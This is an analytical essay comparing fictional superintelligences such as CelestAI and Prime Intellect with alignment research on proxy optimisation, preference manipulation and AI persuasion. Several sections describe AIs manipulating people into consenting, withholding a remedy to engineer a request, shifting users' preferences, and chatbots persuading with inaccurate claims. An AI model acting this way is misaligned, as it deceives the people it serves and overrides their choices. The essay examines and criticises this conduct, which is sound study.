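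Suppose the site begins with 1 unit of each listed attribute and 7 of each unlisted one, for a total of 16. As the robot shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four attributes stand at 5 and the sum is 20, so at first the robot seems to be doing an excellent job. The designers would like it to stop there, but its score is still rising, so it continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the others. The total is then about 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

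The loss in this version is limited because the unlisted attributes can't go below zero. The general theorem removes that comfort under the following conditions:

1. The proxy never changes, leaves out at least one attribute and always gives a higher score for more of anything it lists.
2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (More exactly, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one.)
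3. At least one unlisted attribute can fall low enough.
4. The robot carries on until it reaches the highest possible proxy score, or keeps raising the score without limit if there is no highest one.

If an unlisted attribute has a low enough floor, the robot will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, however terrible, whatever optimisation method it uses. Diminishing returns make the second condition likely, because each extra unit of revenue then does the human less good for the resources it uses.

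The humanoids come closest to meeting the conditions. Their directive is fixed, it leaves out freedom and purpose, and another restriction nearly always adds a little safety. They reduce freedom almost to its minimum. Whether that minimum is low enough depends on how bad a completely supervised life is, and people can reasonably disagree about this as long as the supervised are warm and well fed.

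Prime Intellect no longer meets the first condition once it has prevented all permanent deaths. Under the First Law, it then gains no further score by taking away people's risks or purposes, so it stops doing that and starts granting wishes. Caroline's losses are serious, but the theorem doesn't imply that they must keep growing.

CelestAI is harder to classify. The word "values" in her goal covers nearly everything the emigrants care about, so the theorem gives them little reason to expect disaster. The theorem applies much better to what her goal leaves out, such as real forests and the aliens outside H, because these compete with Equestria for matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum, as the forests do. But that minimum is zero, so the loss is limited. An emigrant who values forests may lose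 a great deal and still gain more from a million happy years.

The model also assumes that the human's utility function stays the same, but CelestAI changes people. Lars's utility could fall a long way by the standards he had as a human and rise by those he has as a pony. The theorem gives no way to choose between these standards. The model also measures success only by what the human cares about, so if no human cared about the aliens, it wouldn't count their destruction as a loss.

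One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine requires the robot to keep every unlisted attribute exactly as it was. If its proxy also scores the listed attributes as the human would, any rise in the proxy score is a real gain for the human. Lawrence's rejected rule about people's surroundings was a crude attempt at something similar. But it is very difficult to keep a machine from affecting the many things that nobody has listed.

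The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the human lists whatever matters most at the moment, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change the world too fast for the human to react. If the robot can waste resources freely, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Prime Intellect fails the condition on speed, because it rewrites physics in under a minute, while Lawrence's brain feels "submerged in molasses". CelestAI takes decades to empty the Earth, which would have left time for several revisions, but Hanna gave nobody the means to make them.

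*Creating Friendly AI* and the theorem both recommend goals that people can revise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), in its survey of related work, lists the theorem among proposals to limit how hard a machine optimises. With the same Three Laws but less power, Prime Intellect would have been only an overprotective machine that appeared on television.

### Knowing what was meant

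Many people object that a machine clever enough to do any of this would know what its makers meant. A superintelligence that can predict Lars's every mood could work out that Hasbro didn't want the Earth dismantled. Yudkowsky expressed a hopeful version of this thought in 2001. He considered a sceptic who imagines an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the Solar System into computing hardware to do it. He said the story alarms an audience because everyone listening can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If a machine could be built that fully understood such judgements, its designers might not have to compromise.

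The usual reply is that knowing what somebody meant is different from being motivated by it. He illustrates the difference between beliefs and goals with a sponge. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. If it learns how water works, it will use the tap instead. But if it wants a burnt sponge, learning about water will only lead it to keep the sponge dry. In CelestAI's formula, understanding people improves her estimate of what each plan will lead to, but doesn't add anything to H or change what counts towards S.

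In one of Yudkowsky's comic dialogues, a programmer tells a machine to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. He protests that this isn't what he meant by love. "So what?" answers the machine, which understands the protest but sees that revising its goals would lead to far fewer copies of him. A patched version decides that its real goal is to make him satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible.

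This reply refutes the claim that intelligence is enough by itself, but literal fulfilment may still be avoidable. Designers might make what they meant part of the goal, and the machine's understanding would then help them. Whether CelestAI is a good guide to real machines is a separate question. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman denies that AlphaGo or GPT has a utility function like hers.

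The next machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue takes the programmer's words as evidence of what a sane version of him would want. It accepts his correction at once, but it transformed the Midwest while they were talking. The final version remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before. It reasons that waiting ten seconds would do little harm if it is right, so it asks him whether he really wants the whole universe turned into copies of himself. CelestAI asks players what they think of the game, but she has no reason to ask whether Hanna gave her the right goal.

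## Whether consent won by a superintelligent persuader counts

CelestAI has to ask every human for permission before uploading them, and almost everyone on Earth eventually gives it. Permission can make an otherwise seriously wrong act acceptable. A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen, for example, is assaulting her unless she has agreed to it. Uploading destroys the body, so if the emigrants' consent is worthless, CelestAI has done something to billions of people that many would call killing.

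### What a valid "yes" requires

Medical ethics usually sets three conditions for consent. The patient must have and understand the relevant information, including the risks and the alternatives. She must have capacity, meaning she can take in this information, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a decision. And she must decide voluntarily, without anyone coercing or manipulating her. A patient can also change her mind at any time before an operation and can stop many treatments after they begin, but an emigrant cannot reverse her decision because she has no body to return to.

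People coerce someone by threatening to make her worse off unless she does what they want. Hanna's definition of coercion seems to cover little more than this. Philosophers disagree more about what manipulation is. Some say a manipulator bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by getting her drunk. Others say he uses her reasoning but gives it faulty inputs, such as a false belief or an exaggerated fear. Still others include pressure short of a threat, such as nagging or making it unpleasant to refuse.

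CelestAI fits all of these accounts at one time or another, and even her appearance is a mild form of influence. TV Tropes points out that people would find it very hard to deal comfortably with her if she didn't look like Princess Celestia, and that she occasionally has to remind them that she doesn't think like a pony or a human. These reminders are honest, but she doesn't change her appearance. She also often lets people believe they are getting the better of her when they are doing what she planned, so an emigrant's feeling that he drove a hard bargain isn't evidence that he decided for himself.

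Lars says yes while drunk, so his consent fails the capacity condition. He would otherwise have met the information condition better than most customers, since he had been selling emigration to the public. His later request to have his dislike of ponies removed is harder to judge. He can now think clearly, he has a month's experience of what he wants to change, and his wish is sincere. But CelestAI kept quiet about the remedy so that after a month he would ask for it himself. If a doctor withheld a drug for a month because the patient would have refused it on the first day, few people would call the patient's eventual request voluntary.

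Hanna has a much better claim to have consented. She wrote CelestAI's goal, so she knows that CelestAI is trying to get everyone to emigrate and can allow for this when they talk. However, she can't check how much of her willingness CelestAI brought about. Thinking hard about a decision normally gives a person some reason to trust it, but less if someone else could predict each step of her thinking and chose what she heard.

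Greg, the soldier in *Always Say No*, agrees while he is bleeding to death. Pain and blood loss don't automatically rule out the capacity to consent. Hospitals accept consent to emergency amputations from people in a similar state, provided they can follow what the surgeon proposes. The lack of any other way to survive doesn't invalidate his consent either, or no dying patient could validly agree to treatment. Greg also knows CelestAI well, and he took the mission after repeated warnings that it would kill him. But CelestAI, his rescuer, let the emergency happen in order to get his consent. Suppose a surgeon knew that a staircase was about to collapse and let a reluctant patient climb it. The surgeon ought to operate afterwards, but the signed consent form wouldn't prove that the patient had freely chosen surgery.

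### The consent rule as a target

Hanna's consent rule doesn't say how CelestAI should feel about getting a "no", and CelestAI's goal gives her an enormous reason to avoid one.

Suppose a life on Earth is worth 2,000 units of satisfaction, and an uploaded life, which lasts far longer and has far more friendship and ponies in it, is worth 90 million. If CelestAI can raise the chance that somebody agrees to upload by 0.01 percentage points, say from 50% to 50.01%, she gains 0.0001 × 90 million, or about 9,000 units. Even if she made the person so miserable that the rest of their life on Earth counted as minus 2,000 units, she would lose only 4,000. She would therefore ruin that life for a tiny improvement in her chances.

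The same figures explain why CelestAI is careful to keep people alive. A man with a 50% chance of agreeing some day has an expected value to her of about 45 million units. A plan with a 1% risk of killing him first lowers that value by 450,000 units, so it is worthwhile only if it raises his chance of agreeing by at least about half a percentage point. She therefore has good reason to protect him from accidents and infections while she lets his job, his marriage and his town fall apart.

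The consent rule, meant to protect people, therefore gives CelestAI a reason to interfere with their lives. Prime Intellect also has a rule about asking permission, but once nobody can die permanently, the First Law gives it little reason to persuade anyone to say yes.

Doctors and researchers seeking consent pose a milder version of the problem. A scientist whose career depends on recruiting volunteers has a reason to want them to agree, so an ethics committee checks what he tells them, limits what he may pay them and may require someone else to ask for their consent. These checks depend on the committee understanding what the scientist is doing. They might not work against CelestAI, which could predict the committee as easily as the volunteers.

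Hanna could have tried to remove the incentive by having CelestAI score a refusal as highly as an agreement. CelestAI would then gain nothing by influencing the answer, but she would also gain nothing by asking the question, explaining it properly or building the centres. Hanna would have needed some other way to make her offer people the choice.

### Everybody is influenced by somebody

A defender of CelestAI can reply that nobody makes a choice free of influence. Parents, friends, employers and advertisers all affect what people want, and a doctor can change a patient's decision by saying that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. CelestAI may be unable to stay neutral even if she tries, because she can predict which answer she will get from anything she says, or from saying nothing.

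But she still decides how to choose among those sentences. She picks the explanation most likely to get a "yes", when she could pick the one that leaves people best able to answer questions about what emigration involves, and accept whatever they then decide. Ordinary influences also conflict with each other. A young man whose mother wants him to stay, whose friend wants him to emigrate and whose employer wants him at work on Monday has to make up his own mind to some extent, because he can't please all of them. CelestAI can arrange for most of what he hears to favour emigrating.

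A persuader who is too effective also makes a person's consent useless as evidence that the choice is good for them. Suppose emigrating would be right for half the people who consider it and wrong for the other half. A frank friend might get a "yes" from 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, so there would be an 80% chance that emigrating is right for someone who says yes to her. If CelestAI gets a "yes" from 95% of both halves, a "yes" leaves the chance at the original 50%.

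The defender might say that emigration is good for nearly everyone. This could be true, but the case for emigration then depends on that claim, and the fact that billions of people said yes to CelestAI adds no support.

### Approval afterwards

Most of the emigrants are glad they went. Approval after the event often matters in ordinary life. A woman whose friends take her to hospital against her will during a psychotic episode may thank them when she recovers. Her thanks are good evidence that they did the right thing, because she could have recovered and stayed angry. CelestAI adjusts every emigrant's mind on arrival and designs nearly everything that happens to them afterwards. If she could make them just as grateful for a terrible mistake, their gratitude isn't evidence that they chose well.

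The emigrants' approval still counts for something. David enjoys magic largely because of things he valued before he emigrated, such as working out hard problems, whereas Lars enjoys being a pony because of the very change he approves of. The more an emigrant's approval depends on values they already held, the better evidence it is that they chose well.

The same problem comes up in research on AI systems that can change the preferences they are meant to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the usual training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. They imagine a user called Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries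 about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues model such cases by letting the person's state of mind change as the machine acts. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores what the machine does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first scores this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores being shown them at +100.

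One natural objective is to add up the scores that Bob gives at the time:

Total = R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₁(second action) + R_θ₂(third action) + …

Here θ₀ is Bob's state of mind at the start, θ₁ his state after the first action, and so on. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories ten times scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A machine with this objective will convert Bob, even though he hated the idea at first. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a very similar objective.

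The obvious remedy is to use only the scores of the person as he was at the start. This protects Bob if he begins as an ordinary man, but if he begins as a conspiracy theorist, the machine will keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a troubled patient wants at his first session may encourage the habits of thought that brought him there.

Another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, reverses Lars's case. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he became a poet he would hate the life. A machine that follows the later self's preferences would change Lars and leave Derek alone, while one that follows the earlier self's would do the opposite. Many people would probably leave both men alone, which neither rule recommends.

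A machine could influence people only when their earlier and later selves would both agree to it. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective like this and compare eight in total. They conclude that each one either leads to influence people would object to or is too cautious to be practical, because the machine could do nothing in many situations.

They also show that the same numbers can support the opposite verdict if the example is retold. Suppose a man who is terrified of doctors scores a visit at −100 before his first one and +100 afterward. His scores match Bob's, but most people would want him to go. CelestAI could say that Lars is like this man. The scores alone can't settle whether she is right, so it also matters that she changed Lars by hiding a remedy from him while he was suffering.

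Bob's case has become less hypothetical since 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs and others in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt them.

### What a fully informed person would have said

CelestAI could instead argue that Lars would have agreed if he had known everything she knew about his future. But Lars wasn't an unconscious patient. CelestAI could have told him the facts and waited until he was sober. If he would have said yes, she didn't need the beer. (The beer doesn't prove that he would have said no, because on the figures above she would have used it for the slightest improvement in her chances.)

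Perhaps the facts wouldn't have been enough to persuade Lars, because no fact about Equestria would overcome his feeling that ponies are for girls. The defender then has to imagine a Lars who knows the facts and has also lost this prejudice. This raises the same problem as Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which is how to decide which changes count as improvements. The problem is worse here because only CelestAI can work out what the corrected Lars would say, and she has a strong incentive to report a "yes".

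Competent adults can also refuse medical treatment for reasons their doctors think are bad. A Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion may die because of a belief her surgeon considers false. In many countries the surgeon still has to respect her decision, even if he is sure she would accept the blood after thinking more carefully about religion.

A defender of CelestAI could still argue that it was right to deceive Lars if an uploaded life really is worth 45,000 times a life on Earth, just as a passer-by is right to drag a drunk man off a railway line. The argument has some force, especially for people who would otherwise die within days. But the passer-by doesn't claim that the drunk man agreed. Defending CelestAI this way means accepting that it uploaded people without valid consent and was right to do so, which is what Hanna wrote her rule to prevent.

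### Chatbots against debate champions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well real AI systems persuade people, in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked by text with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by nearly 12 points relative to a control group. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

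The models were most persuasive when told to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Fitting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, and never more than one. In Iceman's story, CelestAI relies heavily on knowing each person, whom she can watch and listen to for months through a PonyPad. The personalised models had only a participant's initial opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, nine details such as age and party, so their results are little guide to what a machine with CelestAI's information could do.

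Persuasion and accuracy also tended to conflict in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims the models had made, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

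In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

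| Human persuaders | How many | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This narrowed the gap, but no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who at first opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

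The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters.

These results make it harder to tell whether the information condition has been met. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false claims, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Someone can therefore leave a conversation wrongly convinced that she is well informed, and a clinic that only asked her whether she understood would record that she did.

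A final experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p relative to a control group, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

CelestAI gets nearly everyone to give up their body and their whole former life, whereas nobody in these experiments stood to lose more than £1. The participants had volunteered for online studies, and the AI systems could only send them text. CelestAI can also empty a person's town, send away the doctor and bring back the dead to talk to them. The effects in the experiments also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9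 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

The fading of persuasion over time would protect a voter better than an emigrant, because CelestAI needs people to agree only once. Hanna could have countered this by requiring a second "yes" after a year without any contact with CelestAI. Judging by the 2026 figures, most of a conversation's effect on someone's opinion would be gone by then. But CelestAI would still control much of what happened to people during that year, and would have the same incentive to secure the second "yes".

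## Why readers see utopia or horror

The essayist Gwern Branwen reports in *MLP* that about half the readers of *Friendship is Optimal* saw a utopia and half a particularly horrifying dystopia. He gives no figures, so the even split is only his impression. The reaction he gives as typical is that living there would be hell but still better than the present world, which seems to combine both views.

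### Delight, unease and what Iceman intended

Steven Bukal, a LessWrong member who read Friendship Is Optimal as a draft, called it a "Really great story" but didn't say whether he would emigrate. He especially liked how Iceman depicts manipulation, showing that anyone who talks to a superintelligence will probably leave in whatever state of mind it wants. He suggested that CelestAI could even contradict herself from one person to the next. He also thought readers from outside the forum might wonder why Lars never tries to shut her down, because they might not realise that by the time anybody wants to, it is already far too late.

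On FIMFiction, the same reader often expressed both pleasure and fear. One of the first readers of *Caelum Est Conterrens* by Chatoyance commented that they had no idea what chaos the PonyPad would cause, "but I want one". The Latin title means roughly "heaven is terrifying", which is also the English title of a fan song.

TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* lists the story under "Misaimed Fandom" because some people had to be told that it was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment. At least one other Optimalverse author also believes that Iceman set out to write horror. Iceman himself describes it more neutrally, presenting it to LessWrong as a story about an optimizer in *Politics Is Upstream of AI* and calling it science fiction in the title of his 2023 blog post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. He mainly wanted other writers to keep CelestAI true to her programming, which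 they could do in a cheerful story or a frightening one.

Even a clear statement of intent from Iceman wouldn't settle the argument, because a writer can try to frighten readers and still describe a place where many of them would be happier than they are now.

*Friendship is Optimal*, a post of 9 April 2016 by the writer of the Eldraeverse stories, calls the story of the same name a perfect example of what happens when the builders of a god get only the tiniest bit wrong. The writer was both appalled and impressed. He considers the story's humans very lucky but still finds parts of the result horrifying.

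### Readers of Prime Intellect

Readers disagree about Williams's world too, but more of those who write about it see horror than utopia. About 6,000 people have rated the novel on Goodreads, and 74% of them gave it four or five stars. These ratings measure how much people liked the book, not whether they would live in Cyberspace. Kristóf Gazsó, who reviewed it on Goodreads in 2021, thought that even a machine doing its best for humanity had produced "absolute meaninglessness" and misery. In January 2026 a reviewer called Jack described the result as a "comfortable, stagnant purgatory" and found this more disturbing than a malicious machine.

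Paul Samael takes a similar view in a review of Williams's novel that another site reposted in February 2024. He thinks that people need to feel something is at stake, and that nothing is at stake once they can do anything and live forever. He also defends the ending against readers who call it "luddite". He reads Caroline as someone who doesn't have all the answers and is reacting in a very human way to what happened to her. He thinks she will probably make her descendants curious about technology by hiding it from them.

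The strongest dissent comes from Matheus, whose 2019 review begins, "The real villain of the story is Caroline". He thinks the world Prime Intellect created is perfect, and accuses Williams of the naturalistic fallacy, by which he means assuming that hunger, pain and death must be good for people because they are natural. In a postscript to his 2014 review, Hugo Sereno Ferreira, an atheist, was amused that most people hope for eternal bliss from their religion but are hostile to getting it from a machine.

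Readers probably react differently to the two stories partly because of whom each one follows. Caroline is miserable for most of Williams's book, and the contented majority stay in the background, so a reader has to make an effort to side with them. Most of Iceman's emigrants are happy whenever they appear, and the aliens are easy to forget. William Hertling noticed this effect in 2012, writing that the ending satisfies Caroline but that she is too flawed for it to satisfy most other people. If Williams had written about a retired teacher who spent six centuries learning languages, the same Cyberspace might have won over many more readers.

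### Compared with what?

In a LessWrong thread about whether AI partners are good for their users, Iceman asked, "Compared to what alternative?" and argued that many men are already suffering (*All of iceman's Comments + Replies*). Roman Leventov, who wanted to restrict such products, objected to companies that make money from the symptoms of loneliness instead of treating its causes. Both could be right, because Iceman was comparing an artificial girlfriend with no girlfriend, while Leventov was comparing her with a society in which fewer people are lonely. Readers of *Friendship Is Optimal* likewise judge David's romance with Butterscotch differently because they compare it with different alternatives.

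The disagreement is even clearer in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi*. Its author had struggled to explain why the world of *Friendship is Optimal* was a dystopia, and so invented a machine meant to be safer than CelestAI. It scans a man called B without harming him and sets up a blissful copy in a simulation. Then it asks for B's body, because the atoms would give the copy ages of extra happiness. It may not touch him without his permission, and it stops trying to persuade him when he orders it to. But it has already arranged for another machine inside the simulation to torture his copies unless he agrees. The author wanted to show that if B's preferences conflict, a machine can't satisfy them in a way he would accept.

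One commenter saw Iceman's world as a utopia because it preserved so much of what people value, and would choose it over the present world. The commenter added that this didn't make it the best possible world, and recommended dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia". The author agreed that people waste a lot of time on such words, but still thought the story's ending was bad. The author also said the characters "got lucky" that it wasn't worse, given what CelestAI can do.

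These two people hardly disagree about Equestria. A reader can think, without contradiction, that it is better than the present world, far better than extinction, and much worse than what a well-made machine could have provided. The same reader might call it a utopia after visiting a cancer ward and a horror after reading Hanna's contract with Hasbro.

The present world may not be one of the options, however. In Iceman's story, another programmer's machine is about to release a plague, so Hanna can't leave things as they are. CelestAI also changes the alternative to Equestria by emptying most of the Earth. A late emigrant can then truthfully say that Equestria is better than staying, but CelestAI deserves little credit for that.

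### Nozick's experience machine

Both sides can accept these comparisons and still disagree about how good life in Equestria is. Much of that disagreement is about whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel to them. The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the standard test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines scientists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. In the tank, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them.

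Nozick expects most people to refuse, and offers several reasons. They want to do things, not only experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and it is hard to say whether somebody floating in a tank is brave or kind. The machine would also confine them to a reality no deeper than what people can make.

David's life as Light Sparks differs in most of these respects. He knows that he is in Equestria. He really solves puzzles, rather than getting the feeling of success from a library of experiences. Butterscotch has a mind of her own by the time he emigrates, so he can really be kind or cruel to her. The philosopher David Chalmers makes similar distinctions between virtual worlds and Nozick's machine in *Reality+* (2022), and argues that people can live fully meaningful lives in a virtual world.

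Nozick's worry about a man-made reality still applies, because CelestAI planted everything Light Sparks discovers about magic for him to find. An emigrant who preferred mathematics would partly escape this, because CelestAI could choose which problems to show him but not which theorems are true.

Equestria is also worse than the tank in some ways. Nozick's user comes out every two years and could decide not to go back, but an emigrant has no body to return to. Unlike the tank, Equestria affects the world outside it.

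Nozick also imagines a transformation machine, which turns people into the sort of person they want to be, and a result machine, which produces any result they want in the world. He finds it most disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them. CelestAI works like the transformation machine when she makes Lars enjoy being a pony. Prime Intellect is very nearly the result machine, and Caroline's complaint about it is close to Nozick's.

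### Whether people would unplug

People who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine may simply prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that they had been plugged into a simulation by mistake and that their whole life so far had taken place in it. They could go back to reality, or stay and have the conversation erased from their memory. He gave different groups different descriptions of their life outside the simulation.

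| What the stranger says about real life | Would stay in the simulation | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The prisoners' answer shows that most people will give up reality if it is bad enough. Half of the artists turned down both reality and a fortune, which is more surprising. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have now, whether or not it is real.

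Later studies broadly support him, but Nozick may still be partly right. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of his participants refused to enter a machine like Nozick's. He also tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all the enjoyable parts in the machine. Leaving aside the effects on anyone else, 55% thought the machine was the better choice for Boris. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were considerably more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to enter a machine, so the tank and the electrodes probably put some people off.

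When De Brigard's students knew nothing about the life outside, 54% chose to leave. About 84% should have left if they cared only about reality, and almost nobody if they cared only about keeping what they had. The result suggests that both matter, although the two researchers used different participants and different stories. The students would also have lost everyone they knew by leaving, which is a good reason to hesitate and not necessarily a bias.

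A human at an Equestria Experience centre judges the simulation from outside, like Nozick's readers, while a pony who has lived in Equestria for a century judges it from inside, as De Brigard's students were asked to imagine doing. Attachment to the status quo would make the human recoil and the pony want to stay even if neither life were better, so the human's disgust and the pony's contentment are both weaker evidence of which life is better than they seem.

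In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check for status quo bias. Under the test, someone who thinks a change would be bad considers the opposite change. If that also seems bad, they should explain why the current state is best. If people had always lived in Equestria and a machine offered to move them to a planet with cancer, earthquakes and real elephants, most would surely refuse. A few might accept because they wanted to see the elephants, and their reasons would be worth hearing because habit couldn't explain them.

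### Friends and puzzles made to order

In a comment on a LessWrong survey, Bukal said he thought he would like wireheading but didn't want it or approve of it. Readers who are horrified by Equestria often seem to have a similar attitude. They accept that they would enjoy it, but this doesn't reassure them. CelestAI's goal is better than wireheading because people can value things other than enjoyment, but she can also change what they value, with their consent, until they like, want and approve of the same things.

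The challenges are easier to defend than the companions. People already spend a lot of time on crosswords, climbing walls and video games designed by others, and they are right to be proud when they do well. But a crossword setter doesn't know who will attempt the puzzle and won't secretly change a clue when someone gets stuck. Before Light Sparks starts a puzzle, CelestAI can predict whether he will solve it. If she only gives him puzzles he is bound to solve, his success still takes effort and skill, but he never risks failing. She could include real failures if he valued them, but she would still choose when he failed.

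Readers who see a utopia can argue that Butterscotch's love is real. Humans have bred dogs for thousands of years to be fond of people, and few owners think their dog's affection is fake for that reason. Other readers will reply that people want more from a wife than from a dog. A person's love is valuable partly because she could have chosen someone else, so her choice shows something about the man she loves. Butterscotch would probably have loved David even if he had been duller, because CelestAI would have made her to love a duller man.

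The Eldraeverse author thinks the worst thing about Equestria is that CelestAI makes intelligent beings to satisfy the values of others "without sanity-and-ethics checking those values first". A lonely man who wants a friend gets one, but a man who wants somebody to bully might get a pony who is content to be bullied, and both man and pony would count as satisfied. Readers who judge a world only by whether its inhabitants are satisfied have to accept this case or add another standard.

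### Bodies, forests and aliens

Hardly any emigrants in Friendship Is Optimal miss having hands. CelestAI adapts their minds to their new bodies, so this isn't evidence either way about whether hands matter. People who move abroad sometimes stop missing the food from home after twenty years, and nobody thinks they have suffered a hidden tragedy. The human body seems a fairly small loss if an emigrant keeps everything she used it for, such as playing the piano or hugging her children.

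The destruction of the Earth is harder to dismiss. G. E. Moore asked readers of *Principia Ethica* (1903) to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and one a heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Anyone who agrees will regret the loss of the forests even if no pony does. Many people disagree, because they can't see how a beautiful world helps anybody if nobody sees it. But the Earth that CelestAI dismantles is also full of animals with lives of their own, and their deaths are bad for them even if millions of happy ponies never know about it.

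The same is true of the aliens, except that some of them could presumably have explained why they wanted to live. How much their deaths affect a reader's judgement depends on the alternative the reader has in mind. As an invented example, suppose CelestAI destroys ten intelligent species and each loss counts as −20. A hostile machine such as a paperclip maximiser would spread through space and destroy the same ten.

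| What happens | Score for humanity alone | Score with the aliens included |
|---|---|---|
| A well-made machine, which leaves the aliens alone | 100 | 100 |
| Equestria | 70 | −130 |
| The world stays as it is | 20 | 20 |
| Humans die out in a natural disaster | 0 | 0 |
| A hostile machine kills everyone and spreads | 0 | −200 |

If only humans count, Equestria is better than every alternative except the well-made machine. If the aliens count too, it is far worse than the present world and even worse than a natural disaster that kills every human. It is still better than the hostile machine, because the aliens die either way. Readers can therefore ignore the aliens when they prefer Equestria to extinction by a hostile machine, but not when they prefer it to the present world. Branwen's typical reader makes the second comparison without mentioning the aliens.

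These figures are valid only if the aliens exist and their losses can be added together. Someone who cares much more about humans than about aliens, or who thinks intelligent life is extremely rare, could reasonably keep the original ranking. But CelestAI finds inhabited planets in Iceman's story, so the second reason doesn't apply there.

### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Judging Equestria against a well-made machine requires some idea of what such a machine would provide. Yudkowsky tried to work this out in a series of essays on what he called Fun Theory, posted in December 2008 and January 2009, which includes "Failed Utopia #4-2". He thought most descriptions of heaven would appeal to an exhausted peasant on the first day and bore him after a few months, so he asked what a typical day should be like for somebody already used to paradise.

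Yudkowsky recommends removing drudgery to make room for better challenges, since making a game easier doesn't always improve it. He thinks people should keep meeting new things and learning from them, do a good deal through their own efforts, and face consequences that matter to them. He also thinks boredom is worth keeping, because a mind without it could find the most rewarding experience available and repeat it forever.

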